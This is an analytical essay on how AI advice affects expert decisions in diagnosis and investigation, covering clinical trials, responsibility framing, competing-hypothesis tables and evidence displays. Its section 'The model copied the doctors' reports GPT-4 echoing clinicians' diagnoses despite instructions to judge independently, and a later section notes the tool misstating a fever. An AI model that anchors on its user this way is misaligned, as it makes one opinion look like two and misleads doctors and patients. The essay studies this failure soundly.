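Answering before seeing the AI's output brought no measurable benefit. The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group, which answered first, but chance could explain the difference (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

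The paper's summary gives 90 per cent for AI alone, while its results section gives 87. The 87 appears to be the mean and the 90 a rounded median, given elsewhere in the paper as 89.5. Both come from the same 30 AI answers, five for each vignette. The clinicians' scores are means, so 87 is the right comparison, and it puts the AI-first group about 2 points behind the AI rather than the 5 implied by the summary. The AI's score may also be slightly too low, because the graders counted only the first three of its seven next steps, which it had not ranked.

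### What the 75 per cent measures

The conventional-resources score comes from the AI-second group's first answers, which those clinicians gave before seeing the AI's analysis. Their rise from 75 to 82 per cent therefore combines the AI's help with any benefit of going back over a case. The trial had no group that revised its answers without AI, so it can't separate the two. Clinicians who knew they would get a second chance may also have tried less hard at first. That effect was probably small, because in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues that used the same vignettes, clinicians with only conventional resources had a median score of 74 per cent.

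Rereading probably explains only part of the gain. The AI-first clinicians had no earlier answers to reconsider, yet they beat the 75 per cent baseline by 9.9 percentage points. The size of some revisions in the AI-second group also suggests that the AI contributed. After clinicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the actionable decisions, which were worth 4 points per case, rose in 52 of 146 cases. In eight of those cases the score went from 0 to 4, probably because the clinician had learned something new.

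Scores on the actionable decisions fell in 12 cases, or 8 per cent. Eleven fell by one point and one by two, a total loss of 13 points, compared with a total gain of 102 points in the cases that improved. Everett and colleagues take the losses as a sign that AI advice can interfere with good judgment. Some may instead reflect ordinary second thoughts, or a grader's slightly stricter reading of a reworded answer. But points on this scale measure harm poorly, because replacing the right diagnosis with a merely plausible one lowers the score by only one point and could seriously harm a patient.

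### The model copied the doctors

GPT-4 had standing instructions to analyse each case independently before considering anything the clinician had written. In the transcripts it often seemed not to, so the researchers examined 29 AI-second conversations and 29 AI-first ones, all about the same two vignettes. In 48 per cent of the AI-second conversations, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses. When the researchers compared clinicians' lists with the AI's answers in the AI-first conversations, which it had produced without seeing any clinician's opinion, all three diagnoses matched in 3 per cent. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52 per cent of the AI-second conversations and 24 per cent of the AI-first ones.

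This is anchoring in a language model. Easy cases do not explain the difference between the groups, because an obvious diagnosis would produce overlap in both. The sample was small and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, but the gap between 14 of 29 conversations and one of 29 is too large to attribute to chance.

A language model generates each word from all the text in the conversation, so the doctor's answer can still influence the model even when it is told to ignore that answer. Everett and colleagues note that training can make this worse because human raters tend to reward agreement. Software could avoid the problem by sending the vignette to the model in a separate conversation, without the doctor's answer, and combining the two opinions afterwards.

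Copying matters because doctors treat an AI's agreement as evidence, and they see the same words on the screen whether the AI copied their diagnosis or reached it independently. In an invented example, a doctor's diagnosis has a 70 per cent chance of being right. An independent AI names the same diagnosis 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 10 per cent of the time when it is wrong, so the AI's agreement raises the chance to 95 per cent. If the AI instead copies the doctor in half of all cases and answers independently in the rest, it agrees with 90 per cent of right diagnoses and 55 per cent of wrong ones, and its agreement raises the chance only to 79 per cent.

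The copying may also help explain why the AI-second group did no better than the AI-first group. A second opinion helps doctors most when it contains something they had not thought of, and a list that repeats their three diagnoses has room for only two others.

### Making the expert think first

Answering before seeing the advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person reason about the case. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in 2021, and their forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

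Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 participants making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. The designs failed particularly among participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need them most. In another study it cites, showing people part of the AI's solution reduced their reliance on wrong answers compared with showing no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

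The most discouraging test with doctors appeared in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, and finally zero. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own.

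In the last ten recordings, participants who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who answered before seeing it. The AI was wrong on all ten and there were only two possible answers, so the groups' final answers agreed with the AI's in 35 and 48 per cent of cases respectively. Because scores varied widely within each group of 24, chance alone would produce a gap of that size almost one time in ten. The result is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and it does not suggest that answering first helps.

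Participants who answered first could see when the AI disagreed with them, but they had no way to tell who was wrong. Suppose a physician classifies 75 per cent of heart sounds correctly and believes the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 per cent. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is right are 0.96 × 0.25 to 0.04 × 0.75, or 8 to 1, so the physician should defer to it. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50 per cent, the odds are 3 to 1 in the physician's favour. Deferring was therefore sensible for anyone who trusted the advertised figure, and few participants found a reason to stop trusting it. Only 12.5 per cent reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5 per cent did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

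Participants who answered first lost confidence in their unaided answers, even though the accuracy of those answers held steady through the experiment. This confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI did. After the first block, both groups' final answers were less accurate than the unaided ones.

A wider body of evidence also gives little reason to insist that the expert go first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those in a sequential hand-off, where one side finishes before the other starts. Schlicker and colleagues mention a reason why doctors may still need to answer first at least some of the time, which is that it could preserve their ability to diagnose without help. An hour-long experiment cannot measure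 that effect.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

The pilots Mosier studied checked automation more carefully when they felt accountable. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling doctors they are responsible improves their diagnoses. The 96 physicians, all in China, each diagnosed ten vignettes. They answered first, then saw advice and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answer if it differed from the AI's.

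The groups differed in what the software displayed about responsibility. One group read that the physician bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. Physicians in the "dynamic" group saw a reminder about accountability when they disagreed with the AI. A control group received no instructions about responsibility.

| | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy, in points |
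|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19.3 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38.3 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4.0 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, although the confidence interval, from −8.9 to 9.8 points, includes moderate effects in either direction. This result is awkward for hospitals and regulators who expect legal liability to ensure that doctors check carefully. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, and it clearly made physicians worse at judging how often they were right. They were probably overconfident, in which case their average confidence was about 88 per cent while they got half of the cases wrong.

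The dynamic group beat the control group by 12.5 points (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Physicians in the dynamic and equal groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses at similar rates, so the 22-point difference in accuracy between them must come mostly from which diagnoses they revised, or what they changed them to. Designers should want this kind of improvement because it does not depend on making experts more or less trusting in general.

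There are reasons to wait for a replication. Each group had only 24 physicians. Liu and Wu did not measure whether anyone felt more responsible, so the reminder may have worked simply by making physicians pause at the right moment. They describe simple randomisation of 105 physicians, yet after nine exclusions each group had exactly 24. Simple randomisation would split 96 people that evenly only about once in 900 attempts, so the survey platform may have been filling quotas. Liu and Wu also raise the risk that a reminder that works for ten cases will be dismissed out of habit after a thousand.

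### What a synthesis can leave out

Automated synthesis makes disagreements harder to notice, because the reader may see only the merged account. Suppose two engineers examine a burnt-out warehouse, and one traces the fire to the lights on the north wall while the other traces it to a heater on the same wall. The summary "Both engineers place the origin on the north wall" would be accurate, but it would omit their disagreement about whether the lights or the heater started the fire, which the investigator needs to resolve.

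A synthesis can also generalise too far. If three studies found that a drug helped adults under 50 with mild disease, "studies show that the drug helps" may mislead a doctor whose patient is 80 and severely ill. A synthesis may also connect facts that the sources do not connect. If a nurse's note mentions a rash and a pharmacy record lists penicillin, "the patient developed a rash after taking penicillin" looks like a summary of both, but neither document says when the rash appeared. This unsupported claim could keep the patient off penicillin for life.

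Links to sources help with only some of these problems. A doctor who opens the nurse's note and the pharmacy record can see that neither supports the word "after". An investigator who checks the sentence about the north wall will find that both reports support it. But to notice that the synthesis left out a disagreement between the reports, the investigator would have to read them in full, which the synthesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

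The trial by Everett and colleagues measured some cruder failures. The tool left out the joint analysis in 10 per cent of AI-second cases, despite being instructed to include it. It also described one patient as having a fever when the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. It withdrew the claim when the clinician objected. The anchoring result is a measured failure of synthesis too, because when the AI has copied a diagnosis from the clinician, the table marks it as coming from both and makes one opinion look like two.

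Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled ten studies published by June 2025. In the studies of medical documentation, quality improved when clinicians worked with language models, but factual error rates were still about 26 to 36 per cent. Rates this high can occur even when nearly every sentence is right. A document with 20 statements, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so not all of the errors came from the models.

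*Human researchers are superior to large language models* (Sollini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) found that humans also did better than language models at a larger synthesis, writing a medical systematic review, which gathers and weighs all the studies on a question. A study in *JAMA Network Open*, reported in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), found that language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the alternatives. A tool with that weakness would be poorly suited to writing a synthesis, because the expert needs the alternatives when the final diagnosis is wrong.

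Everett and colleagues gave every clinician access to the synthesis table, so their trial can't show whether it helped. They argue that their design explains the clinicians' improvement, because Goh and colleagues had found no significant improvement when doctors used an ordinary chatbot on the same vignettes. The AI alone scored about as well in both trials (medians of 92 and 89.5 per cent). But 32 per cent of the doctors in Goh's trial had never used generative AI before, compared with 8 per cent in the later one. Practice with chatbots could account for some of the improvement, and so could seeing a full AI analysis of every case without having to ask for it.

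### Does the expert make the result worse?

All of these designs leave the final decision to the expert. An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argues that this will increasingly harm patients. Its authors include the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla, who holds stakes in OpenAI and a medical AI company. According to Medical Economics, they argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, having a doctor correct its errors is likely to make results worse.

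Doctors who review an AI's answers improve on its accuracy only if they correct more wrong answers than they reject right ones. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctors correct three of its ten errors. To improve on the AI, they must reject fewer than three of its 90 right answers, or about 3 per cent. If the AI is right in 98 of 100 cases and they still correct 30 per cent of its errors, they must reject fewer than about 0.6 per cent of its right answers. The radiologists who did best in Spitzer's experiment rejected between 6 and 9 per cent of GPT-4's correct diagnoses.

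The main evidence for the essay's claim is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, only some of them in medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that people with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3. The combination did better than people alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

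Comparing a team with the better of the person and the AI sets a demanding standard, partly for a statistical reason. If the person and the AI are equally good and both scores contain some luck, the higher score was probably lucky, so a team of the same ability will seem worse. This can explain a small average loss, but not why the result depended so much on whether the person or the AI was stronger.

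Three medical trials also found that doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. In Goh's trial, doctors with a chatbot did significantly worse than the chatbot alone. Everett's clinicians did not beat GPT-4 even with a tool designed for collaboration, although the difference was not statistically significant. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians averaged 28.97 points alone and 33.62 with AI, while the AI alone averaged 33.80. Wang and colleagues likewise found that doctors with AI did not always outperform AI alone, but their pooled estimates are very uncertain. Two studies gave an average gain of 4.9 points over doctors working alone, but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

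AI systems have also improved since most of these experiments. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results come in. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the details. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for physicians using textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

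*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, was criticised because its physicians, who scored 20 per cent, had worked without references. The 2026 study largely addresses that objection. Its physicians scored 22 per cent without references and 14 points more with them, which was still 47 points below MAI-DxO. The study did not test physicians and MAI-DxO together, so it does not show that a physician would have lowered the system's score. It does show that AI can be much stronger than physicians working alone, and Vaccaro's human-AI combinations fell short when the AI was stronger.

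Experts do sometimes improve on the AI. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports how health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations of end-of-life care in intensive care. An estimated 85 per cent of ratings were 4 or higher for physician-revised AI drafts, against 65 per cent for physicians' own explanations and 53 per cent for unrevised AI drafts. A physician can fix one bad sentence in a draft and keep the rest, whereas a doctor who doubts a diagnosis usually has to accept or replace it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found the losses mainly in tasks that required a decision.

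### What the comparisons leave out

Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the *JAMA* essay acknowledges. Vignettes supply the findings in advance, and language models have been trained on many case reports written in that style. MAI-DxO had to request its information, which partly answers this objection, but the information still came from a written case with a known answer. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them independently.

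Doctors in these experiments also have less information than they would at work. In April 2026, another study in *Science* gave an OpenAI model and physicians information about emergency patients. The model's diagnosis was correct or nearly so in 67 per cent of cases and the physicians' in 55 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) adds that the model used text alone, while doctors in practice also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which the record may not mention. This is a good reason to expect doctors to add more in a hospital than in an experiment, but how much more has not been measured.

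The doctor at the bedside may also catch mistakes that an AI cannot detect, such as a blood result filed under the wrong patient's name. Average accuracy gives such mistakes too little weight. Suppose an AI alone makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, ten of them grave. If a grave error does 100 units of harm and any other does 5, the total harm is 1,450. A doctor who overrules good advice might raise the number of errors to 120 but catch six of the ten grave ones. Total harm would fall to 980, even though accuracy dropped by 2 percentage points.

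This argument depends on doctors catching the grave errors, and the heart-sound experiment suggests that they often won't. In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues mismatched the sound and the picture as a further sign that something was badly wrong, and participants still accepted many of the AI's answers. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting a failing system, because they can watch for changes across many patients. If an AI that used to report murmurs in 20 per cent of patients starts reporting them in 5 per cent, a doctor with ten patients might see none instead of the expected two. Even at the old rate, that would happen by chance about one time in nine. A hospital with 400 patients would see the count fall from about 80 to about 20.

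## How to show several hypotheses against the evidence

Most of the experts in these experiments saw a single answer or a list. An investigator weighing several possible explanations also needs to see how well each one fits each piece of evidence. Pareschi proposes the interference map for this purpose. Nobody seems to have tested one with users, but researchers have tested similar displays. The best-known is a table designed for intelligence analysts.

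### Heuer's table

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the habit of settling on a favourite explanation and then collecting support for it. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works row by row, rating how consistent each item is with every hypothesis. The analyst deletes any item that fits them all equally, adds up only the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis, and ranks the one with the lowest total first. Finally, the analyst checks how far the result depends on a few items and lists future events that would change it. Heuer calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his own chapter on it, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

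Working along the rows is a good idea. A doctor who starts from appendicitis and looks for support will write down the fever, but one who starts from the fever is more likely to remember that Crohn's disease also causes it.

Ignoring the consistent ratings is much harder to defend. Suppose the ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and a fire investigator has five pieces of evidence. Arson gets +2 on four of them and −2 on the fifth. The heater gets 0 on four and −1 on the fifth. ACH adds up only the negative ratings, so it ranks the heater (−1) above arson (−2), although none of the evidence supports the heater.

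Heuer's later co-author Randolph Pherson justified the rule by citing the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting theories. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, replies that Popper meant strict refutation, which requires observing something that could not happen if the theory were true. Evidence in an investigation is rarely that decisive. It may also be missing because someone hid it, so a hypothesis can look bad for lacking evidence that nobody could have expected to find.

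Niemoczynski's alternative is to rate how well each hypothesis fits each item of evidence from 1 to 5 and choose the highest total. In his example, analysts ask whether India is secretly testing nuclear weapons. Concealed testing scores 20, natural earthquakes 15 and no testing 11, whereas he says ACH would choose earthquakes. But the earthquake and no-testing hypotheses overlap, since an earthquake is what the analysts would have recorded if India were not testing. The method also makes it easy to overrate concealment. Suppose instruments find no radioactive traces, which is certain if there was no test and 70 per cent likely if there was a well-hidden one. The missing traces are then mild evidence against a test, even though a hidden test would explain them. Niemoczynski has not tested his table and leaves that to future research.

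### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it, while the rest worked however they liked.

The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe. If the traits are independent, the probabilities are 46 per cent for the Conda, 31 for the Dengo, 15 for the Bango and 8 for the Acanda.

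| | ACH group | Free to choose a method |
|---|---|---|
| Noted all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered which evidence separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% (of 16) |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

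The ACH group was more thorough but hardly more accurate. The groups were so small that the result in the last row is compatible with ACH raising or lowering the success rate by about 25 points, so it doesn't prove that the method is useless.

The population shares probably explain part of the disappointment. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows how strongly the traits favour it. The Acanda get 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6, and the Conda get 46 ÷ 30, or about 1.5. On the traits alone the two tribes are almost level, and the Conda come out far ahead only because six times as many people belong to them. ACH has no step for taking population shares into account, so an analyst who filled in the table perfectly could still have picked the Acanda.

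Analysts in the ACH group also did not follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, and 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence, as most of the untrained analysts did. Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a table without being told to, so the experiment mostly compared Heuer's rules with homemade tables and does not show whether using a table helps.

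After the main task, the same analysts gave each tribe a probability. The four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. This improvement was larger than any that ACH produced, and software could make the adjustment without analysts needing any training.

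In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, a task with no right answer. Each person judged whether six suspects were gang members or street artists, using a background check and two informants of varying reliability. The researchers checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with the reliability that person had assigned to each source. ACH brought no benefit on any of these checks. The judgments of people who used it also tended to differ more between pairs of cases with the same structure, by 22 points compared with 18 for people who did not use it.

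The most useful finding for a designer is that worthless evidence still affected the ratings in ACH tables. If a participant thought an informant's claim was as likely to be false as true, it should have had no effect, but it got about 32 per cent of the weight of a claim that was certain to be true. A table cell prompts people to enter a rating, and they seem to respond to what a claim mentions even when they don't believe it. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment in which ACH users treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious.

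In an earlier test that Dhami and colleagues summarise, ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with some. Only 24 people took part, and the experienced ones showed less bias to begin with.

The layout of the evidence may affect which hypothesis people choose. Researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in one of three forms and counted how many chose the hypothesis that looked best on supporting evidence alone. The figure was 62 per cent with Heuer's layout, 67 per cent with paragraphs of text, and 39 per cent with a version of Heuer's table that put the hypotheses in rows instead of columns. This may be because people read along a row more easily than down a column, and so take in the evidence against a hypothesis as well as the evidence for it. The study used a single problem with two hypotheses, and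 its result may not apply to specialists. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets who used Heuer's layout, two thirds still weighed the evidence both for and against.

### Argument maps, Bayesian networks and prediction sets

In 1991 the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed the theory of cognitive fit to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables had produced conflicting results for years. The theory holds that a display helps when its form matches the task. Graphs are better for seeing trends and tables for looking up figures, and a reader with the wrong one has to translate it first. An investigator has both kinds of task. A diagram suits finding the hypothesis with the most evidence against it, because that means looking for a pattern, while a table suits finding out why a tool counts the petrol towards arson, because that means looking up one entry. Vessey was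 writing about numbers, so applying her theory to arrows between sentences is an extrapolation.

Argument maps look the most like interference maps. They put each claim in a box and draw lines to it from the reasons for and against, and a reason can have its own objections. "The owner wanted the insurance money" might support arson, and "the policy had lapsed" would attach to that reason rather than to arson itself. Charles Twardy reported in 2004 that students on a course built around argument mapping gained more than three times as much in critical thinking as students taught in other ways. Those students spent a whole course learning to draw the maps, so their gains are weak evidence of what an expert would get from glancing at a finished one. A related study, summarized by Dhami and colleagues, added argumentation schemes to ACH. The schemes prompt users to set out their conclusions and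 premises and to raise critical questions about the argument. People who used the combination made their assumptions more explicit and their reasoning easier to repeat, but the study had only 20 students, and it is unclear whether their conclusions were more accurate.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. For the warehouse fire, an arrow would run from each electrical fault to the fire, and confirming one fault would lower the probability of the other. Nicole Cruz and colleagues found in 2020 that lay people solved complicated probability problems better with beginner-friendly network software than with general training in probability. Like the students with their argument maps, the participants built the diagrams themselves. A person reading a machine's diagram may not know what every arrow means, as someone who had chosen them all would.

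A prediction set is a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a stated rate. Its length varies with the case, and it leaves out the evidence. To build one for diagnosis, a designer takes past cases with known answers and finds the cut-off score that the right diagnosis passed in, say, 90 per cent of them. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis that passes. A list of one or two suggests an easy case, and a list of eight indicates that the tool can't narrow it down. This is more informative than listing five diagnoses for every patient, the format that did worst with radiologists.

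The 90 per cent is an average over all patients. If the list contains the right diagnosis for 97.5 per cent of easy cases and 60 per cent of hard ones, and four cases in five are easy, the average is 90 per cent. A doctor who trusts that figure in a hard case will be far too confident that the list contains the right diagnosis. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the old ones.

Most tests of prediction sets have used lay people and everyday tasks such as labelling photographs. Jesse Cresswell and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more accurate with prediction sets than with lists of fixed length that contained the right answer equally often. Dongping Zhang and colleagues found the same year that prediction sets were no better than ordinary predictions for easy images, and sometimes worse, but had some advantage for unfamiliar ones, especially when the sets were short.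 Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez found, also in 2024, that people did better when the software prevented them from choosing anything outside the set. That result counts against giving the expert the last word, although an expert might have better reasons than a lay person for going outside the set. Historians can't use prediction sets for a case like Ludwig's, because they don't have a collection of similar deaths with known causes from which to calculate the cut-off.

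### Evidence for hypotheses the expert chooses

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller (not the doctor who worked on QMR) proposes that tools stop recommending answers. In his alternative, evaluative AI, the expert picks a hypothesis and the tool gives the evidence for and against it. The tool can also filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the expert decides which to explore. QMR's critique of a doctor's own diagnosis was an early version of this idea.

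*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for diagnosing skin cancer. The user selects a diagnosis and sees which features of the image count for it and which count against it. The tool measures each feature by its weight of evidence, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a reader can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. If petrol by the door favours arson by 30 to 1, its weight is about +1.5, and if a lapsed insurance policy counts against arson by 3 to 1, its weight is about −0.5. The weights add up to +1, or 10 to 1 in favour of arson.

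User tests of evaluative AI have produced conflicting results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made better decisions than people who saw a recommendation, and they followed wrong advice significantly less. The study measured decision quality with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.81, while someone who is 60 per cent sure gets 0.36. The improvement therefore came at least partly from people being less confident when the model was wrong, which is valuable if they can order another test but less so if they must decide at once. People were still more likely to accept correct advice when they saw a recommendation.

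*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Participants engaged little with the evidence and seemed to think much like people who use ordinary AI advice. The two experiments differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. But a display of evidence can only help people who read it, and the maze experiments suggest that people will skip it when reading takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

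One objection to evaluative AI is that it takes more time, because the expert has to go through several hypotheses instead of checking one answer. In *From Evidence to Decision*, participants who used evaluative AI took about as long as those who saw a recommendation, but a doctor with a dozen possible diagnoses might take longer.

Confirmation bias seems to me the

 more serious worry. An expert who chooses the hypotheses may ask only about a favourite. A doctor who suspects appendicitis and asks for the evidence will see the fever and the pain listed in its favour, and may never ask about Crohn's disease, for which the tool would have listed the same two findings. Miller's framework allows for a contrastive display, in which the tool shows what favours one hypothesis over another. The fever and the pain would then drop out, and the timing of the symptoms would be left. The doctor has to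 ask for the comparison, however, so a tool that never volunteers a rival gives little protection.

### What the published interference map leaves out

Pareschi's interference map deals with the Italian murder case, in which the country's highest court upheld the conviction. He argues that some of the laboratory findings fit the verdict poorly. Readers can judge the form of the diagram without deciding whether he is right.

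Six hypotheses are in a band across the middle, with seven observations above and below them. Black arrows from observations to hypotheses show support, and red arrows show conflict. Solid red lines mean strong conflict and dashed ones medium conflict. Thicker lines mean stronger effects.

According to Vessey's theory, such a diagram should suit an investigator who wants an overall impression, because a hypothesis with several thick red arrows stands out at once. Dhami and colleagues mention one encouraging study of a related display, from 2008, in which Cook and Smallman found that graphics led naval personnel to attend less to confirming evidence. But seven observations and six hypotheses allow up to 42 arrows, and following one arrow through a tangle is slower than finding a cell in a table. A missing arrow could mean that the observation is irrelevant or that nobody has considered it.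 Some colour-blind readers will also struggle to tell dark red from black.

The larger problem is that the map doesn't show interference as Pareschi's formula defines it. The formula's interference matrix records how hypotheses affect one another, but the map has no arrows between hypotheses. In the warehouse example, the matrix cut arson's share from 33 per cent to 9 because the two electrical hypotheses resembled each other. An investigator looking at a map of that case would see decent support for arson and nothing to explain the drop. The simplest fix is to print each hypothesis's share both with and without interference. An investigator who saw a large gap between the two would know to check the matrix, which could sit in a small grid next to the map.

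### Redrawing the table for Ludwig II

Pareschi uses a table to compare hypotheses about the deaths of Ludwig II and his physician, Bernhard von Gudden. A tick means that the hypothesis fits the observation.

| Hypothesis | Both died together | Drowning | Ludwig did not drown | Gudden's injuries | Seizure | Doubtful insanity | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
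| Murder | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Struggle | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Medical accident | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Entangled conflict | ✓ | ✓/✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Pareschi describes the hybrid hypothesis, "entangled conflict", as a situation in which Ludwig resisted his removal from power, and suicide, resistance and political suppression coexisted. It has six and a half ticks, against five for murder. It would also rank first under Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence that conflicts with each hypothesis, because it has no full crosses.

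The first column has a tick in every row, so it doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, and Heuer would delete it. That would lose useful evidence, because the ticks don't show how likely each hypothesis makes it. A struggle between two men could easily kill both, whereas a seizure that killed the king would not normally kill his doctor.

The second and third columns both record the same disputed fact, whether Ludwig drowned. Medical accident has a cross in both columns, so it is marked down whether or not he drowned, while the hybrid gets a tick in one and half a tick in the other. Using probabilities would prevent this, because the chances of drowning and not drowning must add up to 100 per cent under each hypothesis. A hypothesis that gives drowning a 70 per cent chance must give not drowning 30 per cent, and one that fits both equally well gives each 50 per cent.

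The last two columns also overlap, because ministers used the doubtful finding of insanity to depose the king, so murder gets two ticks for largely the same affair. Suicide gets a cross for political pressure, although losing a throne is a plausible reason for despair. The cross seems to mean that suicide doesn't explain the pressure. That is true but irrelevant, because the manner of Ludwig's death isn't needed to explain why his ministers had turned against him.

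The hybrid hypothesis needs the most work. In one of Pareschi's framings, suicide was "staged as a political cover". A staged suicide is a murder made to look like suicide, so it belongs in the row for murder. If "political suppression" means only that ministers deposed Ludwig, every hypothesis includes it. One testable version is that Ludwig walked into the lake to kill himself, Gudden tried to stop him, and both died in the fight.

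The table below uses that version. Each number is a likelihood ratio relative to suicide alone. The figures are invented to show the method, and a historian would replace them.

| Hypothesis | Gudden dead, with injuries | Reports of seizures | Death within days of the deposition | If Ludwig drowned | If he did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Status of the evidence* | *Injuries reported, no thorough autopsy* | *Reported, cause of death unproven* | *Undisputed* | *Disputed: use one of these two columns* | *Disputed* |
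| Suicide alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Murder alone | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 7 |
| Struggle alone | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Medical accident alone | 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Suicide attempt and struggle | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 2 |

The column on political pressure is now about timing, which helps somewhat to distinguish the hypotheses. A king might kill himself, fight his keeper or be murdered because he had been deposed, but a natural collapse in the same week would be a coincidence.

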